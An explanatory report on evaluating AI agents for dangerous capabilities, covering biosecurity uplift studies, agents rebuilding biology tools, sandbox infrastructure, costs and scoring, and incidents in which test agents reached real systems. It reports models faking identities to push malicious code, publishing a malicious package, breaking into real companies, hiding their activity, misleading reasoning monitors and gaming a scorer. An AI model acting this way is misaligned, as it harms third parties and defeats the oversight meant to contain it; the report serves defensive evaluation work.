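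Novices seem to benefit more from language models when the whole task is digital. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study of eight sets of in silico tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study and the laboratory trial used models from roughly the same period, so newer models don't explain the difference. But the study measured the accuracy of answers, while the trial measured the completion of physical tasks, so dividing 4.16 by 1.4 wouldn't show how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory.

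The trial isn't a worst-case estimate, because a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better or recruit somebody with experience. But the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, and participants completed tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Participants who succeeded had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or obtain the materials themselves.

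Other studies in real laboratories don't yet settle how much models help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists two small trials from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI helped. In the other, with ten, the results favoured the group with AI, but the trial was too small to support a conclusion.

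AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. The first finding concerns planning, so it is compatible with the small effect on physical work that Hong and colleagues found. The second comes closer to contradicting their result, but it doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without the model.

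Developers are still releasing models with less direct evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical project using either an early version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders judged that Beam gave less help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. No published laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' appears to have tested 2026 models.

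### Agents that rebuild biological tools

Building biological software is computer work, so a simulated environment can reproduce it almost completely. Some developers keep such software private or restrict access to it, partly to prevent misuse. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that coding agents could help people get around these safeguards by modifying tools or building their own.

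In October 2026, AISI published *ReproBAIT*, a collaboration with SecureBio that tested whether agents can recreate such tools from a scientific paper (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The agents had the paper or only its abstract, along with training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. A separate machine tested the finished tool and compared its score with the original's, so 100% meant equal performance on the chosen measure.

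The study covered three tools. On a private program for designing molecules, all four models that took part averaged between 99.2% and 101.6% of the original's score. On ProteinMPNN, a public tool that proposes sequences for a given protein structure, the best result was 112.5%, from Claude Opus 5. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't regard the agents' versions as better tools than the originals, because the agents optimised for one measure and the original developers had broader aims. The average cost per attempt was $12.73 for the private tool and $19.22 for ProteinMPNN.

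No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, about 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that creates new ones. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but their proteins almost entirely lacked a common structural element found in 98 of the original tool's 100 examples.

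The failures are also hard to interpret, because RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limits. Twelve hours on one processor may be too little. The researchers would have to raise the limits until the original code worked before they could attribute the failures to the agents. The same check on ProteinMPNN gave 89%, which shows that its time limit was reasonable.

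Some agents may have remembered the public tools from their training. An automated judge found signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only 3 of the 24 attempts at the private tool. The results for the private tool are therefore better evidence that agents can work from a description, although it was also the simplest of the three tools. Access to the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score only from 84.5% to 92.2%, so publishing just an abstract may give a developer little protection. However, the agents received the training data, and an imitator who couldn't obtain it would have a much harder task. Refusals limited this study too, because Claude Fable 5 wouldn't attempt the work.

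All the scores come from computer checks. A molecule can be chemically valid and still have no useful effect in a living cell, so the study shows that agents can rebuild parts of a tool, but not that the resulting designs would work. Researchers could test whether the designs work by having a laboratory make a sample of harmless ones from both the original tool and its copy.

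## The infrastructure that runs the environments

In the study of rebuilt biological tools, the agent worked for 12 hours on one machine, and a second machine tested what it had made. Every simulated environment depends on infrastructure like this, and faults in it affect the scores. An agent that fails because a server never started gets the same score of zero as one that lacks the skill, unless the software records why it failed.

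### One run from start to finish

In the engineering firm example described earlier, the agent starts on an employee's laptop and has to steal a design. At the start of each attempt, the software loads a clean copy of every machine from an image, a file that holds the machine's complete contents. Without this reset, an agent could use anything an earlier one left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on a target. A score from such a run partly measures the earlier model's work.

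Every machine also has to start properly. If each of 20 machines has an independent 1% chance of failing to start, about 18% of runs begin on an incomplete network (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), and the agent may spend hours looking for a backup server that never started. Wrong network settings can do more harm. For example, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes environments that had unintended internet access.

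The software then starts the agent with its instructions, tools and token budget, and connects it to the model, which often runs on its developer's servers. An expired access key can stop the run at this point. If the scaffold has updated automatically since the last run, the tester is now measuring a different system and may not notice.

The model writes a command, the software runs it inside the range, and the model receives the output. Some commands never finish. On the interactive tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the software stopped any tool call after 180 seconds and returned an error, and the agent could then continue. On a monitored range, such a limit could cut off a slow, quiet scan and push the agent towards noisier methods. The researchers also allowed the model 90 minutes for each reply and repeated any run in which a reply took longer.

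Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once. In the same study, once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts of it with a summary written by the model. If the summary leaves out a password, the agent has to find it again.

The software also records every command, output and token count, along with how the run ended. It should keep these records outside the range, because an agent with administrator rights could delete anything stored on the machines it controls.

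A scoring program then checks the outcome, and it can fail too. The researchers used only 86 of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench, a set of command-line exercises, because the scoring program didn't reliably return a result for the other three.

Finally, the software saves the evidence and destroys the copy. If it crashes before then, the machines may keep running, which costs money and takes up space that other runs need. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes an emergency clean-up for leftover containers, and AISI's *inspect sandbox* documents a command for doing this manually.

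Testers usually repeat runs that failed because of a technical fault, but excluding the failed runs can bias the results. The two Astra models had median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours on Zero Energy. If the equipment had a 1% chance of failing in each hour, about 86% of 15.4-hour runs would finish, compared with 65% of 42.6-hour runs. Faults would therefore remove more of the slower model's runs, and more of the slow runs within each model, so the remaining runs would make both models look faster than they are.

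### Containers and virtual machines

Containers on the same computer share the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer's memory and processors among the virtual machines.

Containers start quickly and need little memory, which suits short tasks that testers repeat hundreds of times. But they share the host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to take over the host, and containers on a Linux kernel can't run a Windows server. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* describes an intermediate option, the microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Singh and colleagues point out that, whichever type testers choose, security still depends on where the images came from, how the host is set up and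 how the network is divided.

AISI runs a hypervisor on powerful physical servers and nests the range's virtual machines inside it. This lets AISI arrange the network almost however it likes and install unpatched commercial software fairly safely. Ghanem explains that AISI also considered building its ranges from containers, using Kubernetes to manage them and extra software to imitate firewalls. With that design, it would still have had trouble running systems other than Linux and monitoring the network as a company would.

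The choice slows testing and limits how many runs can happen at once. Each layer of virtualisation has to pass some operations to the layer outside it, which slows work that uses the disk or network heavily. Virtual machines also need more memory than containers. Suppose a range has 20 virtual machines with 4 gigabytes each, or 80 gigabytes in total. A server with 512 gigabytes can run six copies of the range at once, so 70 runs take 12 rounds. At 15 hours per round, the test lasts seven and a half days. If containers could do the same job with half a gigabyte each, the server would have memory for about 50 copies, and the test would take two rounds.

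Virtualisation can also reduce fidelity, as it did when AISI had to turn off some of Zero Energy's Windows protections.

### Inspect and the engineering playbook

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a framework it open-sourced in 2024. An Inspect evaluation consists of a dataset of tasks, a solver that determines how the model attempts them, and a scorer. The solver can be a single question to the model or a full agent scaffold. Because these parts are separate from the model, testers can replace the model and leave everything else unchanged.

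An agent that runs commands also needs a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) describes a design in which Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so the answer key and the key for accessing the model can stay outside too. The separation isn't perfect, because Inspect has to process whatever the sandbox returns. AISI was already considering the risk that an agent might use that output to attack Inspect's own code.

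The toolkit has three plugins. One uses Docker Compose to run small groups of containers. Another uses Kubernetes, which can start and stop containers as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, and is meant for high-risk evaluations. An accompanying protocol helps testers decide how strictly to limit the agent's tools, its access to the host computer and its access to the network. An agent solving a CTF, for example, may need almost unrestricted tools but no internet connection.

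Testers can also rent sandboxes. PyPI's *Inspect Sandboxes* describes a package that runs each task on a cloud provider's machines while Inspect stays on the tester's computer. Testers can then run more tasks at once than one computer could handle, but this puts the tasks on another company's servers, which may be unacceptable if the tasks are secret.

In June 2026, AISI published an engineering playbook that describes the rest of its infrastructure in five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing framework, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that an organisation can check what its staff send and control spending. "Run" provides researchers' computers and data, and "Scale" provides the computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

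Shared software saves evaluators from building all this themselves. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Shared software also makes results easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect could affect several organisations' results in the same way, and comparing those results would not reveal it.

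### The four parts of CAGE

Inspect is a general framework. Liu and colleagues built CAGE, the toolchain for AgentCyberRange, because they found that existing software gave limited support for running different command-line agents under one interface and for checking the results of cyberattacks.

An agent adapter translates the task and step budget into the commands that a particular agent program expects. For example, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are command-line agents that start and log in differently. A tester can add another agent by writing an adapter and preparing an image, without changing the tasks.

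The agent manager creates an isolated container for each attempt and records the model's actions and token use. It also records why the attempt ended, so testers can tell a login failure from an attempt in which the agent ran out of steps.

The benchmark manager sets up a separate copy of the targets for each attempt, checks that they are ready and cleans up afterwards.

The verifier looks for evidence of what the agent claims to have done. If the agent reports a way to read a website's database, the verifier checks whether the method can retrieve a random string from it. On the networks, it looks for the agent's marker files. If the task requires full control of a machine, these files must be in a folder reserved for the administrator.

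The verifier also prevents some false successes by comparing each web flaw with the benchmark's list, so an agent can't get credit for a different flaw of the same type. But the agents' scores also left out genuine flaws they found that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for generating images.

Shared software doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 had no agent program of their own, so Liu and colleagues ran them in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models. A poor match between these models and Claude Code may partly explain their lower scores.

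### Conversations and laboratory tasks

A persuasion test needs a reliable store of conversations, but usually no virtual network. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises testers to reproduce a system's memory and session history, because earlier interactions can affect its behaviour. For a companion chatbot, a tester could store 30 earlier conversations and load them before every run. Each model would then have the same starting point, but most would be continuing a relationship that a different model had built.

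The tester also has to use the same model for the simulated person across evaluations. In the shop tests described earlier, the same agent did better when a newer model played the customer. A tester who changed the customer model between evaluations could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

Experiments with real people need a platform that can recruit participants, assign them randomly, save their ratings and contact them again. Participants must consent and be free to leave. Telling them in advance exactly how the model will try to persuade them may put them on guard, so researchers sometimes give the full explanation in a debriefing afterwards. They can also use the debriefing to correct false claims, which is the closest equivalent to cleaning up after a cyber run.

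Biology tasks depend on scientific programs, databases and simulated instruments. A search for similar DNA sequences may give a different answer after the database grows. A robot program may stop working if the manufacturer renames a command in its simulator, even though the experimental plan is still sound. Testers therefore need to save the exact versions of the software and databases they used.

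Testers also need to restrict hazardous content. A complete record of a successful run could help someone cause harm, so the usual practice of recording everything and sharing it widely is unsafe. Testers can limit access to a few authorised people, but this leaves outsiders with less evidence to check the score.

### What the runs cost

Suppose an institute tests 7 models 10 times each and allows 100 million tokens per run. If every run uses its full allowance, the test takes 7 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $35,000.

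Agents use so many tokens because the model has to reread the transcript before each action. If the transcript averages 65,000 tokens, an allowance of 100 million tokens covers only about 1,500 actions. Many providers charge much less for recently processed text, which probably explains why AISI's actual costs were lower than these token counts suggest. AISI calculated a cost of $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus, so 70 runs would cost $5,950. The same 70 runs would cost about $83 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 each.

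Machine time adds to this. In AgentCyberRange, the average network attempt took between 81 and 111 minutes, depending on the system. The tests without hints ran six systems three times on each of eight ranges, which makes 144 attempts and about 225 hours. Tests with hints add more hours, and an AI defender uses additional tokens.

Expert time can cost more than either. Six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, helped build AgentCyberRange, and AISI's Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Four specialists paid $10,000 a month each would cost $200,000 over five months, nearly six times the token bill in the example. Reusing a range for several generations of models spreads this cost, but the range becomes outdated and its solution is more likely to leak.

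Testers can spend less on tokens without lowering the highest token limit they test. If the software records when the agent reaches each milestone, a single 100-million-token run also shows how far the agent had got after 10 million tokens. This works best if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent that knows it has only 10 million tokens might take a more direct route. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops each test once its estimates are precise or stable enough.

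Low-budget results are useful in themselves. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) observe in *Beyond Success Rate* that evaluations of security agents commonly measure peak offensive capability with generous budgets. Those results are relevant to a well-funded attacker, but models may rank differently for a petty criminal with $50 to spend.

### Ageing software, leaks and withdrawn models

An environment that never changes becomes less realistic as companies update their systems. Updating the environment can remove the planted weaknesses or open an unintended route, so the designer has to retest all of it. Ghanem notes that even companies struggle to keep realistic copies of their own systems up to date.

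Updates also make old and new scores hard to compare, so testers can run an older model on both versions. If it completes 50% of attempts on the old version and 30% on the new one, with enough runs to rule out chance, the new version is harder for that model. The drop may differ for other models, so running several older models gives a better comparison.

The comparison becomes impossible if a developer withdraws the older model. Withdrawal also affects persuasion tests that use a hosted model as the simulated person, though testers who get enough notice can run the old and new simulators side by side. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy of an open-weight model, although it may imitate a person less well than the best hosted one.

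Leaks also reduce a test's value because a model may remember a published solution from its training data. Keeping a task off public websites doesn't remove this risk entirely, since a tester who uses a hosted model still sends parts of the task to the model's developer. A contract can forbid the developer to train on this material, but the tester usually can't check whether the developer complies.

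### Open and secret environments

Liu and colleagues argue that the shortage of open ranges makes it harder to notice emerging cyber risks early, because few people can test new models on complete attacks. They have published AgentCyberRange's tasks and software, so others can repeat the tests, look for scoring errors and try models that the original team did not test. Such checks can catch errors like the one in the airline benchmark, where an agent that returned nothing outscored a working one.

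Openness also makes cheating and memorisation easier. Once solutions to AgentCyberRange circulate, a model can recall them, and the previously undisclosed vulnerabilities no longer test whether it can discover an unknown flaw. Someone could also use an open range with automatic scoring to train a better attacker by rewarding a model for each machine it takes over.

Secret environments avoid most of these problems, but the public has to trust the organisation that runs them. AISI disclosed the router error that gave models a better starting position on Zero Energy, but outsiders could not have found it from the success rates alone.

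Evaluators can publish the software that runs their tests while keeping some tasks private. AISI does this with Inspect, which runs many of its tests, so other researchers can examine the framework. But a sound framework can still run a flawed range, so another institute would need confidential access to the range to check it.

AISI could also publish its ranges once they no longer distinguish between the strongest models. This would let outsiders check earlier results with little effect on future tests. The Last Ones is a candidate, but the open-weight models that AISI tested did much worse on it than Mythos Preview. Publishing the range could help someone train them to carry out the attacks they couldn't complete.

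## Keeping agents inside the environment

Human attackers download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws online throughout an attack, so an agent without an internet connection may fail at something it could do for a real criminal. Safeguards distorted the biology scores, and they interfere with cyber tests too. Anthropic (2026) ran the cyber classifiers of three released models over records of capture-the-flag attempts, and all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack.

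Testers who want a realistic result therefore have reasons to give agents internet access and switch off the safeguards. But an agent told to attack something can then reach people outside the test. Agents did this in tests run by AISI, which had allowed internet access on purpose, and by Anthropic, whose agents had it by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

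### AISI's open connection

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models, when agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions described earlier. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), most of them were part of one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent, running Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them.

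A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers several cases close calls because avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

The agent also left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, inviting other agents on the same challenge to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used what it had left. Resetting a range between runs doesn't reset the public internet, so the runs were not independent, which weakens any comparison between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), but some of those 9 runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one had.

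AISI noticed the behaviour three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

### Anthropic's mistaken connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left machines that should have been offline with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

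| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Broke into the real company, took user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A document told staff to install a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | The session timed out while the agent was preparing another package |
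| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Attacked real systems that it took for other contestants' targets | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The agent ran out of tokens |

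PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter the company's live database.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Irregular similarly reports a rate below 1 in 10,000 for its advanced simulations, with incidents usually occurring after hundreds of turns. Such a low rate is only partly reassuring, because testing a model before release takes thousands of runs. If each run had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching a real victim, there would be a 22% chance of at least one such incident in 5,000 runs.

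### Faults in the design of the tests

In its August post-mortem, Irregular says that a fictional company in one of its evaluations shared a name with a real one. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a mid-sized company's database. Irregular normally checks that an invented name is free, but it missed a little-known domain, and models from a few of its customers attacked that domain. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the agents kept to them. Because people register new domains all the time, Irregular now thinks evaluators should repeat the check before each run. A designer could instead use an address ending in ".test", which nobody can register because internet standards reserve it for testing, but the agent would then know from the ending that the company is fake.

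The prompts made the confusion worse. Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it had no internet access, and did not specify in any of them which systems were off limits. An agent that believes it is offline and then reaches a website has some reason to think the website is part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because an instruction still applies if the connection is open. AISI had set no such rules because it had not thought them necessary for models trained to behave well.

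Several agents were also working on tasks that they couldn't finish, or thought they couldn't. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. Other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed, so this can't be the whole explanation. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that letting agents end a broken task without penalty would have helped. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run and gave it a command for doing so, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. When they started the replay later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before and during its attack, but the command never worked.

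These tests had no monitor designed for them. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of outside evaluators' records, after the runs had ended. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools are of little use here because they also flag the attacks the agent is supposed to carry out. A useful monitor has to distinguish permitted targets from others.

### What the models reasoned about their targets

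In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because the models mistook those systems for part of the exercise. It based this conclusion on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Anthropic has since withdrawn it, because a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its actions.

Early on, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package would in that case be a real and unacceptable attack. It soon decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged them. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly judged this of only 1%.

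Anthropic treats this difference as evidence of biased reasoning, but it could have other causes. The fresh copies saw the evidence without the prompt that denied internet access, and researchers asked them directly whether it was real. The original had read the false prompt and often didn't comment on the question.

The results of another experiment are harder to explain as honest confusion. The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11% without the added signs, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, as it had before. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22%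 of replays.

Opus 4.7's reasoning, by contrast, described the company as real. When researchers interrupted replays to ask whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given that permission, it always answered that it had none. Adding further signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced that share to zero.

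The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens deciding whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But in replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

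All of this evidence is indirect. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when researchers described its answer as a private note. Language models classified most of the answers, and no edited replay reproduces the original run exactly. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real, but these tools can produce false translations. AISI reports mixed evidence and can't say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

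### Security errors or misconduct by the models

In its July report, Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. There is a good case for this reading, because the testers told the agents to attack, gave them false information about the network and removed the safeguards. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all of the incidents.

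Irregular also sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour, because the real domain was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. Poor protection is a better explanation of why the attacks succeeded than of why agents attempted them.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, blamed the models more directly, telling The Indian Express that those in AISI's tests had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions". Inventing identities to win someone's trust is deceptive, but AISI's evidence doesn't establish that the models meant to deceive real people. They would not have meant to if they took the maintainers for characters in an exercise.

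The best evidence that the models' conduct mattered comes from giving several models the same faulty test. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of its runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The exact rates are uncertain, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour. When models did cause severe harm, they had also correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. But the test's design alone cannot explain why the models differed so much.

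Evaluators' errors let agents reach real systems, and the models' conduct helps explain what the agents did there. Anthropic now accepts both causes. It describes the misconduct as biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task, and found no sign that its models pursued goals of their own. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, also looks for causes in the model's behaviour.

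### Containment and its cost in realism

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model itself, and evaluators have to check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, to find weaknesses that a check for open connections would miss. Without internet access, however, the agent can use only tools that are already installed. If it fails, the tester may not know whether the agent lacked the skill or lacked a program that any real attacker could download.

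Letting the agent reach a list of approved sites restores some of this realism. However, the most useful sites often accept contributions from strangers. GitHub and PyPI offer many of the tools an agent might need, and agents took some of their most serious actions on these two sites. To be safe, the list would have to allow downloads from such sites but block new accounts and uploads, which would prevent the tester from studying attacks that depend on publishing something.

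For those attacks, a tester can put a copy of the service inside the environment. If an agent publishes a malicious package on a copied registry, only the simulated company can install it. But the copy takes work to build and update, and it lacks the original's users. A language model can play the users, as in Anthropic's simulations, but Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated users' messages may sound machine-written and reveal the test. Even a perfect copy might not convince a model that it is real. The internal research model took a missing file and some very fast replies as signs of a simulation while it was on the real internet.

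Live monitoring can make a connection safer without removing it. Anthropic's new monitor blocks attempts to leave the environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. However, every false alarm ends a valid run, and the model's reasoning may mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which checks records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning misled it into treating everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was left out. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. Testers would therefore do better to check each run both with and without the reasoning.

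Clear rules in the prompt barely reduce realism, since human penetration testers also work within an agreed scope. But the rules are weak protection in a long run, such as the Mythos 5 incident, which lasted almost 1,900 actions. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable. This is straightforward on a range with a planted route, but not on one like Zero Energy. Evaluators can still check that the target is running and give the agent a working way to stop. Giving it a way to stop may lower scores, because an agent may give up on a task it could have completed.

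AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that the institute has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Its researchers now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI considers these changes only the first phase, but they were enough for it to resume most testing.

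Anthropic will consider allowing internet access in tests of unreleased models if evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Irregular considers controlled access essential to some realistic tests and plans to publish a white paper on when to allow it. Irregular usually has two or three days to complete an evaluation, so any new checks will have to fit into that time or extend it.

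## Scoring runs and reading the numbers

Whether a run counts as a success depends on what the scoring program looks for. The success rate over many runs also depends on how many tokens the agent may use and how the tester treats runs in which the agent cheated.

### Four ways to score a run

Cyber tests usually check whether the model found a hidden string, count the milestones it reached or inspect the environment's final state. If no program can check the outcome, as with a written plan, a person or another model has to judge it. All of these methods can produce false passes and false failures.

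| Scoring method | How a failed run can pass | How a successful run can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden string | The agent gets the string without carrying out the attack | The agent controls the machine but overlooks the string |
| Milestones | The agent triggers a step without the skill it stands for | The agent takes a route the designer didn't foresee and skips steps |
| Final state | Something other than the intended action produces the same state | The agent achieves the aim in a form the program doesn't recognise |
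| Human or model judge | The answer is fluent but wrong | The answer is right but short or unfamiliar |

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a search of its past runs for false passes. On Cybench, the collection of CTF challenges used in the university study, agents passed by finding flags or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of runs. On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, at least 4.8% of runs passed because the agent crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw. A stricter check would require something that only the intended attack can produce, such as the random string that CAGE's verifier retrieves from a website's database.

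Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that model judges can prefer longer answers, favour text written by themselves or similar models, and miss things in the middle of a long transcript. Some start doing the task themselves instead of grading it. Human judges often disagree about subjective qualities such as harmfulness, so testers need several judges and a rule for combining their ratings.

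The tester also has to decide which answer counts if the agent may submit more than one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* allowed up to 999 submissions per run and scored the best one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially on a medical one where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scoring the best submission is reasonable for a cyberattack, because the attacker can usually see which attempt worked, but it is a poor choice for laboratory advice, because a novice with five different protocols may not know which one is right.

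### Average steps and full completions

On a range with milestones, the average number of steps and the number of full completions can rank two agents differently. Suppose agent A completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs but stalls after step 10 in the other 7, for an average of 16.6 steps. Agent B reaches step 28 in every run but never finishes, so it averages 28 steps.

If the harm requires full control of the network, only A has shown it can cause that harm. If a criminal could steal the customer database at step 20, B would succeed in every run and A in only 3 of 10. Testers can avoid choosing between the two rankings by reporting the share of runs that reached each milestone. Readers can then look up the milestone that matters for their threat model.

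### How much ten runs can show

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer one completed it in 6 of 10. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10 runs, it gives about 31% to 83%. The wider interval of 26% to 88% quoted earlier for the same result comes from a more conservative method.

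Luck could explain much of the difference between the two versions. If they were equally good and had nine successes in 20 runs between them, their success counts would still differ by three or more about 37% of the time.

More runs narrow the interval, but only for the network on which the tester ran them. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all company networks and 10% of the time on the rest, so its average is 50%. If a tester chooses m networks at random and runs the agent r times on each, the typical error in estimating that average is

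√(τ²/m + v/(mr))

where τ is the spread between networks (0.4 here) and v is the average variance of a single run on a given network (0.09). A thousand runs on one network give a typical error of 40 percentage points, because the tester has measured either an easy network or a hard one very precisely. Ten runs on ten different networks give a typical error of about 16 points.

For its short tasks, AISI accounts for variation between tasks and between runs of the same task. It draws tasks at random from its results, draws runs within those tasks, and recalculates its estimate. It repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the estimate varies. This wouldn't work with a single range, because every draw would contain the same network.

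### Token budgets and claims about best performance

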